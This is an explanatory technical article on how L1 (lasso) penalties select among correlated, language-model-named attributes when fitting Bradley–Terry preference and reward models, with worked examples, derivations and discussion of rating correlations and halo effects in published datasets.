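# How L1 penalties choose among correlated attributes in models of human preference

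## How a preference model with named attributes is fitted under an L1 penalty

A preference model is a statistical model that gives the probability that a person picks one option over another. Developers of AI chat systems train such models on preference pairs, each of which contains two responses to the same prompt and a record of which one a person chose. The trained model then serves as a reward model, which assigns every response a single number (its reward), and the developers tune the chat system to produce responses with a high reward. The whole procedure is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

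Most reward models use a neural network to compute a response's score as a weighted sum of thousands of unnamed internal quantities, so reading the weights doesn't explain why one response scored higher than another. A preference model with named attributes instead uses understandable properties, such as detail, politeness or use of examples, and gives each one a weight. An L1 penalty, also known as the lasso, sets many of those weights to exactly zero, leaving a short list of attributes. It is harder to determine whether the remaining attributes are the ones people care about.

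It is hard to infer the reason for a choice because two options usually differ in many ways at once. *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) gives the example of a student who picks Brown University over Penn State. Brown's small classes probably influenced the choice, but Brown also comes earlier in the alphabet, and a standard preference model treats the two differences as equally plausible reasons.

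### From responses to attribute differences

A language model first proposes the attributes. Wojtowicz and colleagues sample pairs of options, ask a language model for reasons to choose each option, and have it condense those reasons into 10 dimensions for moral dilemmas and movies, or 15 for wines and chatbot responses. Each dimension has a name and a description of its low and high ends. In *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models*, Arnaudo, Bennouna and Martin (2026) do something similar with replies from an online debating forum and end up with 29 attributes, including "concrete illustrations" and "confrontational tone".

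Next, a language-model judge scores every response on every attribute. It can score responses one at a time, say from 0 to 10, or compare two responses and pick the one with more of the attribute. In the second case, a small statistical model for each attribute converts the comparisons into scores. Wojtowicz and colleagues consistently got better ratings from comparisons. The method may matter less for predicting choices. Using their 29 attributes, Arnaudo and colleagues correctly predicted which of two replies was more persuasive 62.6% of the time from direct scores and 61.4% from comparisons, each with a margin of error of more than three points.

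The next step is to subtract the second response's score on each attribute from the first's. If the first response scores 8 on detail and the second scores 6, the attribute difference is +2.

The last step fits a Bradley–Terry model, in which the log-odds of choosing one response over another equal the difference of their rewards. With $x_{ij}$ for the difference on attribute $j$ in pair $i$, and $w_j$ for the weight of that attribute,

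$$\log\frac{P(\text{first chosen})}{P(\text{second chosen})}=\sum_{j=1}^{d} w_j x_{ij}.$$

The model is a logistic regression on the attribute differences. Suppose detail has a weight of 0.8 and politeness 0.3, and the first response is 2 points more detailed and 1 point less polite than the second. The log-odds are 1.6 − 0.3 = 1.3, which gives a probability of about 79% that a person chooses the first response. Anything that adds the same amount to both rewards, such as an easy prompt, cancels in the subtraction.

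### The penalized likelihood

Without a penalty, the fit picks the weights that make the recorded choices most probable. The L1 version adds a charge on the sum of the absolute weights:

$$\hat w=\arg\min_{w}\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\!\left(1+e^{-y_i\sum_j w_jx_{ij}}\right)+\lambda\sum_{j=1}^{d}|w_j|.$$

Here $n$ is the number of pairs, $d$ is the number of attributes, and $y_i$ is +1 if the person chose the first response and −1 otherwise. The first term is the average negative log-likelihood, which is small when the model gives high probability to the choices people made. The penalty strength is λ. When λ = 0, the fit is ordinary maximum likelihood, and when λ is large enough, every weight is zero. The kept set is the set of attributes with nonzero fitted weights.

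The L1 penalty produces exact zeros because it rises by λ per unit as a weight moves away from zero, however small the weight is. A weight stays at zero unless moving it improves the fit faster than that. The ridge (L2) penalty uses the sum of the squared weights instead, usually written $\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_j w_j^2$. This penalty is nearly flat near zero, so even a slight improvement in fit moves the weight. Ridge therefore shrinks weights but almost never removes an attribute.

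Both penalties depend on the units of the scores. If the judge scored detail from 0 to 100 instead of 0 to 10, detail would need a weight a tenth as large for the same effect on the reward, and would pay a tenth of the L1 charge. The usual remedy is standardization, which divides each attribute by its standard deviation so that all of them have variance 1. Schauberger and Tutz (2017), in *BTLLasso*, do this by default and point out that only the standardized weights allow comparisons of effect size between attributes. (With attribute differences it is safer to divide without subtracting the mean, because swapping the order of two responses should do nothing except flip the sign of every difference.)

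Analysts usually set the penalty weight λ by cross-validation. They split the pairs into, say, ten parts, fit the model on nine of them at a range of values of λ, and measure how well each fit predicts the choices in the tenth. They repeat this with each part held out in turn and keep the λ with the best average. This selects λ for prediction, and neither cross-validation nor the penalized likelihood includes a check on whether the kept attributes are the right ones.

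### When attribute differences move together

Two attributes are correlated, in the sense that matters here, when their differences rise and fall together across preference pairs. Here are six invented pairs:

| Pair | Detail | Use of examples | Politeness | Chosen response |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | +3 | +2 | −1 | first |
| 2 | +2 | +3 | −1 | first |
| 3 | +1 | +1 | +2 | first |
| 4 | −1 | −2 | +1 | second |
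| 5 | −2 | −1 | +1 | second |
| 6 | −3 | −3 | −2 | second |

Detail and use of examples form a correlated group, with a correlation of 26/28, or about 0.93. The 26 is the sum of the row-by-row products of the two columns, and the 28 is the sum of squares of either column. Politeness has a correlation of exactly zero with both.

Either of those two columns predicts all six choices on its own. People may have wanted detail, and detailed responses happened to contain examples. Use of examples would then be a stand-in, meaning an attribute that predicts choices because it is correlated with one that drives them. Or people may have wanted examples, with detail as the stand-in, or they may have wanted both. A pair in which the more detailed response had fewer examples would best distinguish these explanations, but the table has no such pair.

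A penalty also keeps the weights finite. In the table, the sign of the detail difference always matches the choice, so increasing the weight on detail always raises the likelihood, and maximum likelihood has no finite solution. Schauberger and Tutz give this as a reason to penalize Bradley–Terry models with many covariates, where the unpenalized estimates tend to be unstable or may not exist. Any penalty that grows with the weights, including ridge, fixes this problem.

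### Why people want few weights

Sparsity is useful partly because people can read a short list of attributes and dispute it. According to *Learning interpretable descriptions of human preferences*, which covers six widely used preference datasets, a list of 5 to 10 concepts also accounts for much of the preference signal that can be predicted from text embeddings (the long lists of numbers with which a neural network represents a text).

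The penalty's other advantage is that fewer pairs should be enough to learn the weights if only a few attributes matter. Yao, He and Gastpar (2025), in *Leveraging Sparsity for Sample-Efficient Preference Learning*, derive error rates for a family of choice models that includes Bradley–Terry. They assume that the true reward is linear in $d$ attributes and that at most $k$ of the true weights are nonzero. They measure error as the average squared gap between the estimated and true reward differences, over the pairs in the data. The table below gives their rates, without constants, and two worked cases. The first has 30 attributes, of which 5 matter, and 1,000 pairs. The second has 2,048 attributes, of which 100 matter, and 800 pairs.

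| Setting | Rate | 30 attributes | 2,048 attributes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Best possible without sparsity | $d/n$ | 0.030 | 2.56 |
| Best possible with sparsity | $(k/n)\log(d/k)$ | 0.009 | 0.38 |
| L1 penalty, fast rate | $(k/n)\log d$ | 0.017 | 0.95 |
| L1 penalty, slow rate | $\sqrt{(k/n)\log d}$ | 0.130 | 0.98 |

One method that attains the best sparse rate fits a model to every subset of $k$ attributes, which takes too much computation when $d$ is large. The L1 penalty is a tractable substitute that nearly matches that rate when the fast rate applies. Both L1 rates require λ to shrink in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$ as the number of pairs $n$ grows.

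These numbers describe how error scales, not how large it is. At the parameter values that Yao and colleagues use as an illustration, the constant in front of the fast rate is several thousand. Sparsity could reduce error a lot when there are thousands of unnamed dimensions, but with 30 named attributes and 1,000 pairs, the fast rate is less than twice as good as the rate without sparsity, and the slow rate is worse. So for the short candidate lists that language models typically propose, the sample-efficiency argument looks fairly weak, and the main reason to use an L1 penalty is readability.

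The slow rate needs only mild conditions: bounded attribute differences, and a curvature condition on the choice model that Bradley–Terry satisfies. The fast rate also needs a restricted eigenvalue condition, which limits how correlated the attributes can be. Let Σ be the matrix of average products of attribute differences. The condition requires

$$\frac{\theta^{\top}\Sigma\,\theta}{\theta^{\top}\theta}\ge\frac12$$

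for every nonzero vector of weights θ that is concentrated on at most $k$ attributes, meaning that the absolute weights on all the others add up to no more than three times those on the $k$. Take two standardized attributes with correlation ρ, and let θ put +1 on one and −1 on the other. The ratio is then 1 − ρ, so any correlation above 0.5 breaks the condition. For detail and use of examples in the invented pairs it is 0.07. (The value ½ is not sacred. A smaller positive floor would give the same rate with a worse constant, but the constant blows up as ρ approaches 1.)

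Under the restricted eigenvalue condition, Yao and colleagues bound the error in both the weights and the predicted reward differences. Without that condition, the slow rate bounds only the prediction error. In theory, then, an L1 fit to a correlated group can predict choices reasonably well, but there is no guarantee that its weights are close to the true ones. Neither result guarantees that the fit keeps the right attributes.

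Their experiments are consistent with this, although they don't test the hard case. On synthetic data with 100 attributes, the L1 fit beat maximum likelihood most clearly when pairs were scarce and few weights were nonzero. But the simulation drew the attributes independently, so it had no correlated groups. On real preference data, they trained only the last layer of a reward model built on Llama-3.2-1B, a small open language model, and the L1 penalty raised test accuracy by at least 3%. The fit kept 4–5% of the 2,048 weights with 800 pairs and 7–8% with 3,200. When they trained the whole network, the gain was 0.9%. The baseline in these tests had no penalty, so the results favour regularization over none but don't show whether ridge would have done as well.

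Yao and colleagues start from the premise, stated in their summary for lay readers, that people usually care about only a few key factors when making choices. That may well be true of one person choosing a phone, but it is less obvious for a dataset that pools thousands of annotators and prompts. Each choice could depend on only a few attributes, and the pooled reward could still depend on many.

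### Sparse weights and sparse activations

In this literature, "sparse" can describe either weights or activations. Weights are sparse when few attributes matter to the reward, and activations are sparse when few features are present in any one response, however many matter overall.

Sparse activations come from a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites a dense vector of a model's internal numbers as a much longer list of features, nearly all of them zero for a given input. Zhang, Shi and colleagues build a reward model called SARM on one in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025). The autoencoder has 16 features for each number in the language model's hidden layer, and it zeroes all but the strongest, keeping a number equal to 3/64 of the hidden layer's size. For a hidden layer of 4,096 numbers, that is 65,536 features, with at most 192 active on any response.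 A linear layer then multiplies each active feature by its weight and adds up the results.

Zhang and colleagues train that layer with the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss and put no L1 penalty on its weights. One can trace the reward of a single response to at most 192 features, which is useful for examining a particular score, but the reward function as a whole still has tens of thousands of weights. Many of them are tiny (a feature for calculations and programming has a weight of about 0.0008). In a model with 30 named attributes and an L1 penalty, by contrast, every response has a score on all 30, but the reward may depend on only 5.

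### Which systems use an L1 penalty

BTLLasso, an R package by Schauberger and Tutz, is the clearest match to the penalized likelihood above, and it predates the current work on reward models. It fits Bradley–Terry models to data such as football results and voters' ratings of German parties. For attributes that enter as differences and have one weight across all objects, it applies a plain lasso penalty and by default chooses λ by tenfold cross-validation. It also has penalties that merge similar effects, for example when a voter's age matters equally to the appeal of two parties. The package is still maintained, and CRAN's *BTLLasso* (2025) lists a release from July 2025.

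Work on language models mostly uses the lasso to filter a large pool of candidate features. *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation* (Movva, Peng and colleagues, 2025) introduced HypotheSAEs, a method that trains a sparse autoencoder on text embeddings and then fits an L1-regularized regression to find the features that predict an outcome, such as which of two headlines drew more clicks. A language model names the features only after they are selected. Movva and colleagues search for the λ that leaves exactly as many nonzero weights as the number of hypotheses they want, rather than using cross-validation, so the number of selected features is the analyst's decision and not a finding. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (Xu, Liu and Ai, 2026) extends the method. Its baseline uses the same kind of L1 fit and takes the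 features with the largest absolute weights.

Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith (2026), in *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis*, compare five ways of finding the concepts behind the choices of language-model judges. One uses the lasso to pick 32 of an autoencoder's 128 features, which helped little compared with training an autoencoder with only 32 features. The lasso version predicted the judges' choices slightly better (0.63 against 0.61 for GPT-5.1, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect) but produced fewer features with reliable descriptions (between 7 and 17, against 18). Wedgwood and colleagues measure prediction for all five methods using logistic regression with a ridge penalty.

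Arnaudo and colleagues apply a ridge penalty to the scores that their choice model estimates for each item, and an L1 penalty to the logistic regression that predicts from named attributes which reply persuaded. Of these recent examples, that regression is the closest to the pipeline described here. Its accuracy was 62.6% with all 29 attributes and 62.1% with the 16 that passed a reliability check, while the reply's word count alone gave 59.3%. They judge what each attribute does for persuasion by counting how often the winning reply scores higher on it, one attribute at a time, rather than by reading the L1 weights.

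Several leading systems from 2025 and 2026 have no L1 penalty on their weights. Wojtowicz and colleagues, whose pipeline otherwise follows the steps above almost exactly, use a ridge penalty, with an optional second squared penalty that pulls the weights towards the values implied by users' corrections. Their list has only 10 or 15 attributes before fitting starts, so a lasso would have little to remove. SARM has no penalty on its weights. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) estimates each feature's effect in a separate logistic regression that controls for response length.

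## Why attributes named by language models overlap

Real ratings contain correlations as high as the 0.93 between detail and use of examples in the six invented pairs. In *HelpSteer2*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) released 21,362 responses to 10,681 prompts, with each response scored from 0 to 4 on five attributes. About 1,000 people in the United States gave the scores, and at least three of them rated each response. The table shows how strongly each attribute correlates with helpfulness in HelpSteer2 and in its predecessor, HelpSteer.

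| Attribute | HelpSteer | HelpSteer2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correctness | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| Coherence | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| Complexity | 0.24 | 0.18 |
| Verbosity | 0.26 | 0.06 |

These correlations are between the scores of single responses. The effect of an easy or hard prompt cancels in attribute differences, so the correlation between differences in helpfulness and correctness could be higher or lower than 0.94. Still, annotators rarely scored the two far apart, so a list that includes both will probably contain a correlated group.

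### Near-synonyms

Some attributes overlap because they are different names for nearly the same thing. *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations* (Jiang, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) uses 15 attributes, some from earlier research and some from prompting language models. One group of near-synonyms is helpfulness, informativeness and relevance, and another is appropriateness, harmlessness and sensitivity. Longer lists have more near-synonyms. The 87 attributes in *JudgeProfile* (2026) include depth, explanatory depth, detail level and elaboration.

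Written definitions don't always prevent overlap. *UltraFeedback* (2023), a preference dataset with ratings from GPT-4, uses "truthfulness" for an instruction that the assistant stick to the facts and never make things up. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) takes its prompts from *UltraFeedback* but prints that same instruction under "honesty", and puts one about admitting uncertainty under "truthfulness". This may be a mistake, but it is an easy one to make because either name fits either instruction.

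Raters distinguish near-synonyms to some extent, and people may do so more than language models. In *Assessing the Potential of Generative Agents in Crowdsourced Fact-Checking* (2025), ratings of a statement's accuracy and truthfulness correlated at 0.71 for human raters and 0.92 for language-model agents. For comprehensibility and truthfulness, however, the correlation was higher for people (0.32) than for the agents (0.20).

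### A general impression of quality

Attributes with clearly different meanings can also have correlated scores, because a judge who likes a response tends to rate everything about it highly. Psychologists call this the halo effect. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) traces the idea to work by Edward Thorndike in 1920.

Suppose two unrelated attributes each have variance 1, and the judge adds the same general impression, with variance $v$, to both scores. The correlation between the scores is then

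$$\frac{v}{1+v},$$

which is 0.5 when the impression varies as much as the attributes do. Taking differences doesn't fix this, because the judge usually has a better impression of one response than of the other. (It does fix severity: a judge who gives every response two points too few on detail has no effect on the difference.)

Language models' scores can also be correlated because a judge that scores several attributes in one reply generates each score with the earlier ones already in its context. *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators* (2024) reports a correlation of 0.979 between GPT-4's scores in this setting, compared with 0.315 for human scores. In *Style Outweighs Substance* (2024), a factor analysis of 12,000 judgments by GPT-4o found that correctness, completeness and style all depended mainly on a single factor. The published loadings imply a correlation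 of about 0.81 between correctness and style, which might seem fairly separate.

Good writers tend to be good at several things, so scores on different attributes can be highly correlated without a halo effect. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 language models score 977 Portuguese exam essays on five competencies. The raw correlations between competencies averaged between 0.48 and 0.79, depending on the judge. After using a statistical model to remove each essay's overall quality and each judge's severity, Sunkavalli found that the residual correlations averaged 0.26 across judges. A separate comparison on English essays found no credible evidence that the models had a stronger halo effect than trained human raters.

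Asking for each competency in a separate call roughly halved the median residual correlation across six cheaper judges, from 0.31 to 0.16. This seems well worth doing before fitting any weights, although it requires more calls and removes only part of the halo effect.

The HelpSteer2 ratings contain weak evidence of a halo effect among people, too. After cleaning, agreement between annotators (measured by weighted kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement) was about 0.79 for both helpfulness and correctness. If we treat that figure as a correlation, the average of three annotators' ratings would have a reliability of about 0.92. Two attributes with independent rating errors then couldn't correlate above 0.92, even if they were really the same property. The observed correlation between helpfulness and correctness is 0.94, so the errors are probably not independent, as one would expect when the same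 person rates both attributes. This calculation is rough because weighted kappa is not exactly a correlation.

### What is left after removing common quality

In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) provide some evidence that separate names for attributes are meaningful even when the attributes overlap. They reanalysed PRISM, a public dataset from late 2023 in which 1,396 participants first said how important seven attributes, including factuality, creativity and safety, were to them. Participants then had conversations with AI systems. Up to four models answered each opening prompt, and the participant rated every answer from 1 to 100, which produced 29,347 rated responses from 21 models. After each conversation, participants also scored their favourite first answer on the seven attributes.

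Chen and colleagues used those attribute scores to build a profile of each model, showing how factual, creative or safe people found it. They built the profiles from half of the participants' scores. In the other half, they tested whether people who cared relatively more about an attribute gave higher ratings to models that the first half considered strong on it. A positive coefficient means they did.

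The mean coefficient over the seven attributes was 0.93, with a standard error of 0.23. But the profiles were very similar, with an average correlation of 0.92 across the 21 models. If every pair of profiles had that correlation, the average of the seven would account for about 93% of the variance in each one. Chen and colleagues call this average "common perceived quality". When they removed it and repeated the test with what was left, the mean coefficient fell to 0.29, with a standard error of 0.08.

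General quality probably accounts for less than two thirds of the original result. The importance scores are relative, so each participant's seven scores sum to zero, and a model that is equally good at everything gains little from them. The units may also have changed. Removing 93% of the variance leaves a profile with about a quarter of its original spread, and rescaling it to the usual spread would turn a coefficient of 0.93 into about 0.24 without changing the underlying relationship. Chen and colleagues don't state whether they rescaled. The estimate is 4.0 standard errors from zero before the removal and 3.6 after, so the evidence for something specific to each attribute is nearly as strong as before.

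Another check supports this. When Chen and colleagues deliberately matched each priority with the profile of a different attribute, the mean coefficient was −0.06. So people do seem to distinguish factuality from creativity, but the information that separates them is a small part of the total variation. An analyst who wants a separate weight for each attribute has to estimate it from that small part. (Single responses may be less extreme than this, because a profile averages over many responses and raters.)

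### Properties that occur together

Some correlations come from the responses themselves. A longer response has room for more detail and is more likely to have headings. In *Feedback Forensics* (2025), a language model compared responses on many traits, and its judgments of factual correctness tended to agree with those of structured formatting, verbosity, examples and confidence. These correlations are plausibly real, but the annotating model's biases may have exaggerated them.

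Counting headings with a program avoids that ambiguity, because the count doesn't depend on a general impression of the response. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) measured formatting this way in *What Wins a Vote?*, using votes from Compar:IA, a French government website where users compare answers from two anonymous models. They fitted an unpenalized Bradley–Terry model with a term for each of 116 models and added the formatting differences, first one at a time and then together. The table gives the change in the odds of winning for a difference of one standard deviation.

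| Feature | Alone | With the other formatting features | With length and language features too |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bold text | +27.0% | +19.0% | +11.0% |
| Headers | +22.3% | +9.1% | +6.8% |
| Lists | +16.8% | +6.6% | +1.7% |
| Emoji | +8.8% | +3.5% | +3.3% |
| Code blocks | +4.8% | +0.8% | +2.4% |

The first two columns use 137,113 votes. The last column uses the 127,092 votes with complete measurements and limits extreme differences, so it is not perfectly comparable with the others. On those 127,092 votes, the estimate for bold text with formatting alone was 20.4%.

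Every estimate shrinks when the other formatting features are added to the model, because the estimate for a feature fitted alone includes part of the effect of whatever usually accompanies it. In a linear model with two standardized attributes, the first attribute's weight when fitted alone is $w_1+\rho w_2$, where $\rho$ is their correlation and $w_1$ and $w_2$ are the weights from the joint fit. Multiplying the five separate estimates would imply that a response one standard deviation ahead on all five features has about 2.1 times the odds of winning, compared with 1.4 times in the joint fit.

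The coefficient for length also shrank. Length had the largest coefficient when Zilinskas and colleagues first added it to the formatting features, but its coefficient fell substantially when they added measures of vocabulary and readability, ending at +8.3%. They conclude that the data can't cleanly separate features that usually appear together. Even with over 100,000 votes, the estimated effect of lists is 16.8% or 1.7%, depending on which other features are in the model.

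Length may also affect attributes that need judgment. In the PRISM data, Chen and colleagues found that participants perceived longer responses as more factual and as covering more viewpoints. The density of numbers and capitalized words, meant to capture factual content, was almost unrelated to perceived factuality.

### How developers choose the pairs

How strongly attributes correlate can depend on which responses a developer compares. A strong model's response will often be more correct, more complete and more coherent than a weak model's. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) build this into their theory in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, assuming that attribute scores rise with overall preference on balance because better responses tend to improve on several attributes at once.

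The two HelpSteer datasets show how much the source of the responses could affect the correlations between attributes. All the responses in the first dataset came from one model. In the second, the two responses to each prompt came from different sources, which included several generations of models and some human writers. Some of the models were given randomly chosen attribute levels to match, to vary the style. The correlation between verbosity and helpfulness fell from 0.26 in the first dataset to 0.06 in the second. Coherence also became less correlated with helpfulness, which Wang and colleagues think is probably because nearly all the newer responses were coherent. The prompts and annotation process changed too, so the responses may not explain the whole difference.

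Language models also have their own stylistic habits. When Zilinskas and colleagues left out the terms for model identity, the full model's estimate for bold text rose from 11.0% to 29.1%, and its estimate for average sentence length rose from 2.3% to 23.7%. A preference model based only on named attributes has no such terms, so an attribute can get a large weight just because it is a habit of a popular language model.

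Filtering can make uncorrelated attributes correlated. Jiang and colleagues wanted HelpSteer2 pairs with a clear winner, so they kept only those in which one response scored higher on all five attributes. This makes sense for their purpose, which was to explain existing reward models, but it would be a bad way to prepare data for estimating weights. If two attribute differences are independent and normally distributed with mean zero, keeping only the pairs in which both have the same sign raises their correlation from 0 to $2/\pi$, or about 0.64.

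### Overlap that pairwise correlations miss

Looking only for large correlations between pairs of attributes can miss cases in which one attribute is nearly a sum of several others. Helpfulness may be one such attribute, since UltraFeedback describes it as providing information that is accurate, relevant, up to date, engaging and educational, among other things.

Suppose five attributes are uncorrelated and have variance 1, and a sixth, thoroughness, equals their sum plus noise with variance 0.25. Thoroughness has a correlation of only 0.44 with each of the five, but together they predict 95% of its variance, which leaves little independent variation for estimating its weight. The restricted eigenvalue condition from the previous section therefore fails even though no pairwise correlation exceeds 0.5. The ratio that has to be at least ½ can be as low as 0.02.

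The variance inflation factor (VIF) detects this. For each attribute $j$, one runs a linear regression that predicts its difference from the differences on all the other attributes, and records the share of variance explained, $R_j^2$. Then

$$\mathrm{VIF}_j=\frac{1}{1-R_j^2}.$$

An attribute unrelated to the rest has a VIF of 1, while thoroughness has a VIF of 21. For detail and use of examples in the invented pairs, $R^2$ is 0.86 and the VIF is about 7.3. Analysts often treat values above 5 or 10 as a warning, though both cutoffs are arbitrary.

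In an unpenalized linear regression, an attribute's variance inflation factor (VIF) is the factor by which its correlation with the other attributes multiplies the variance of its estimated weight. This is only approximate for a Bradley–Terry model, because pairs with a near-certain outcome carry less information. If the differences in attribute scores between paired HelpSteer2 responses were as correlated as the scores themselves, correctness would have a VIF of at least 9 in a model that also included helpfulness. Estimating its weight as precisely as that of an uncorrelated attribute would then take roughly nine times as many pairs. Collecting more pairs of the same kind would reduce the error but not the VIF.

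## Why the L1 penalty keeps one of two correlated attributes

When two attributes are correlated, an unpenalized fit estimates both weights imprecisely. An L1 fit often gives one attribute all the weight and the other exactly zero, which can make the result look more certain than the data justify. The reason is easiest to see when the attributes are perfectly correlated.

### Exact duplicates

Suppose a judge gives detail and completeness the same score on every response. Their attribute differences are then identical in every preference pair, so the model's predictions depend only on the sum of the two weights. If the best sum is 0.3, the weights could be 0.3 and 0, 0.2 and 0.1, or 0.15 and 0.15. All three splits give the same predictions, and they have the same L1 penalty because the absolute weights add up to 0.3 each time. Zou and Hastie (2005), in *Regularization and variable selection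 via the elastic net*, prove that for any two identical attributes, every split of the best sum minimizes the L1-penalized loss, provided the two weights don't have opposite signs.

Ridge has a unique answer here because it charges for squares. The squared weights add up to 0.09 when one attribute has everything and to 0.045 when each has half, so ridge splits the weight equally. With $k$ identical attributes, according to *Evaluation of the lasso and the elastic net in genome-wide association studies*, each gets 1/k of the weight it would get if fitted alone. (The exact share is slightly larger, because splitting the weight lowers the ridge charge and therefore the shrinkage.)

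A program that fits the lasso still has to return one set of weights, and which one depends on the order of its computations. scikit-learn's *Linear Models*, part of the user guide to a Python library, describes coordinate descent, which adjusts one weight at a time, taking the attributes in column order or at random. If all the weights start at zero, the first duplicate the program reaches gets all the weight that the penalty allows. The second stays at zero because raising its weight would no longer improve the fit by more than it increased the penalty. If the analyst listed the attributes alphabetically and the program took them in column order, it would keep completeness and drop detail.

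In the same guide, a different algorithm fits a lasso to two identical columns and gives them weights of 0.6 and 0. A Bayesian version of ridge gives each column a weight of about 0.5 on a similar toy dataset.

Ryan Tibshirani (2012), in *The Lasso Problem and Uniqueness*, shows how much solutions can differ when there is more than one. All solutions make the same predictions, and no two give an attribute opposite signs, but they can keep different attributes. In one example, Tibshirani generated an outcome as −X₁ + X₂ + X₃ and added a fourth variable equal to the average of X₂ and X₃. Two algorithms kept different sets of variables for the same data and λ. The table shows the range of weights each variable can have across all solutions.

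| Variable | Lowest weight | Highest weight |
| --- | --- | --- |
| X₁ | −0.893 | −0.893 |
| X₂ | 0.246 | 0.869 |
| X₃ | 0 | 0.623 |
| Average of X₂ and X₃ | 0 | 1.247 |

Some solutions drop X₃, which helped generate the outcome, and keep the average, which didn't. An analyst can compute these ranges for any fitted lasso by linear programming, which seems a sensible check when the attributes a program keeps look odd.

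Non-unique solutions are probably uncommon in preference models. Tibshirani shows that, for both squared error and logistic regression, the solution is unique with probability one when the attributes have continuous values. This result doesn't cover a judge's whole-number scores, but two separately scored attributes will rarely match across hundreds of pairs. Non-unique solutions are more likely when someone has computed an "overall quality" attribute from the others.

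Even with standardized attributes, an L1 penalty can lead a model to use such a summary attribute in place of the attributes that actually make up the reward. Suppose the reward is the sum of two uncorrelated attributes, each with variance 1. Giving each attribute a weight of 1 incurs a penalty of 2λ. The average of the two, rescaled to variance 1, produces the same reward with a single weight of √2, which reduces the penalty to about 1.41λ.

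### Near-duplicates

With near-duplicates, the solution is normally unique, so the data determine which attribute stays. A short derivation shows how. It replaces the logistic loss with squared error, which gives equations that one can solve by hand:

$$\hat w=\arg\min_w\;\frac{1}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(y_i-\sum_j w_jx_{ij}\Big)^2+\lambda\sum_j|w_j|.$$

As before, $y_i$ is +1 or −1, and each attribute difference has variance 1. Let $c_j$ be the correlation between attribute $j$ and the choice, and let ρ be the correlation between attributes 1 and 2. (Strictly, these are averages of products, because nobody has subtracted the means.)

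An attribute's leftover correlation is its correlation with the part of the choice that the model hasn't yet explained, $y_i-\sum_j w_jx_{ij}$. As the attribute's weight rises, the fit improves at a rate equal to this correlation, and the penalty grows at rate λ. At the solution, the leftover correlation is exactly λ in absolute value for every kept attribute and at most λ for every dropped one.

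Suppose attribute 1 has the higher correlation with the choice, so that $c_1>c_2>0$, and that ρ is positive. When λ is above $c_1$, both weights are zero. Just below $c_1$, only attribute 1 has a weight. Its leftover correlation is $c_1-w_1$, which must equal λ, so

$$w_1=c_1-\lambda.$$

Attribute 2 still has a weight of zero, and its leftover correlation is now

$$c_2-\rho w_1=c_2-\rho(c_1-\lambda).$$

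It enters the model when this exceeds λ. Rearranging gives the entry condition:

$$\lambda<\frac{c_2-\rho c_1}{1-\rho}.$$

Suppose attribute 1 is detail, which has a correlation of 0.30 with the choice, and attribute 2 is completeness, which has a correlation of 0.28. Their correlation with each other is 0.9. Detail enters at λ = 0.30, but completeness enters only at λ = (0.28 − 0.27)/0.1 = 0.10.

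| λ | Weight on detail | Weight on completeness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.30 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.20 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 |
| 0.10 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 0.226 | 0.026 |
| 0 | 0.253 | 0.053 |

At λ = 0.15, the L1 penalty gives detail a weight of 0.15 and completeness a weight of 0. If completeness had the 0.30 correlation with the choice and detail the 0.28, the weights would swap, and they would indicate that people care about completeness and not about detail. Ridge at the same penalty strength gives weights of about 0.18 and 0.10, and the same swap would only change them to 0.10 and 0.18.

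One can rewrite the entry point of completeness as

$$c_1-\frac{c_1-c_2}{1-\rho}.$$

The delay between detail entering the model and completeness entering it equals the difference in their correlations with the choice, divided by 1 − ρ, where ρ is the correlation between the two attributes. With ρ = 0.9, a difference of 0.02 produces a delay of 0.20. The delay would be 0.04 at ρ = 0.5 and 0.02 if the attributes were uncorrelated. At ρ = 0.94, the correlation between helpfulness and correctness in the HelpSteer2 ratings, the delay would be about 17 times the difference.

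High correlation between two attributes isn't enough for the L1 penalty to exclude one. If detail and completeness had exactly the same correlation with the choice, they would enter the model together with equal weights, even at ρ = 0.99. But exact ties almost never occur in real data.

When $c_2$ is less than $\rho c_1$, completeness can't get a positive weight. If its correlation with the choice were 0.25 instead of 0.28, its weight would stay at zero until λ fell to about 0.01 and then become negative, even though people usually choose the more complete response.

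The squared-error formulas also apply to the Bradley–Terry fit after a change of scale. When the weights are near zero, the average logistic loss is approximately a squared-error loss in which λ is half as large and the fitted weights are twice as large. Detail would therefore enter the logistic fit at λ = 0.15 and completeness at about 0.05. The value for detail is exact because it depends only on the slope of the loss at zero weights. The value for completeness should be a good approximation because most predicted probabilities are still fairly close to one half.

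### The corners of the diamond

Plotting the weight on detail against the weight on completeness also shows this. In *Regression Shrinkage and Selection via the Lasso*, Robert Tibshirani (1996) originally described the lasso as the best fit subject to a limit on the sum of the absolute weights. On the plot, the weights within that limit form a diamond whose corners lie on the axes, where one of the weights is zero. The corresponding limit for ridge is a circle, which has no corners.

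Combinations of weights that fit equally well form ellipses around the unpenalized solution. For detail and completeness, these ellipses are long and thin, because moving weight from one attribute to the other hardly changes the predictions. At ρ = 0.9 they are about 4.4 times as long as they are wide, and their long axis is parallel to the upper-right edge of the diamond. (With exact duplicates they become straight lines parallel to that edge, which is why every point on the edge is a solution.)

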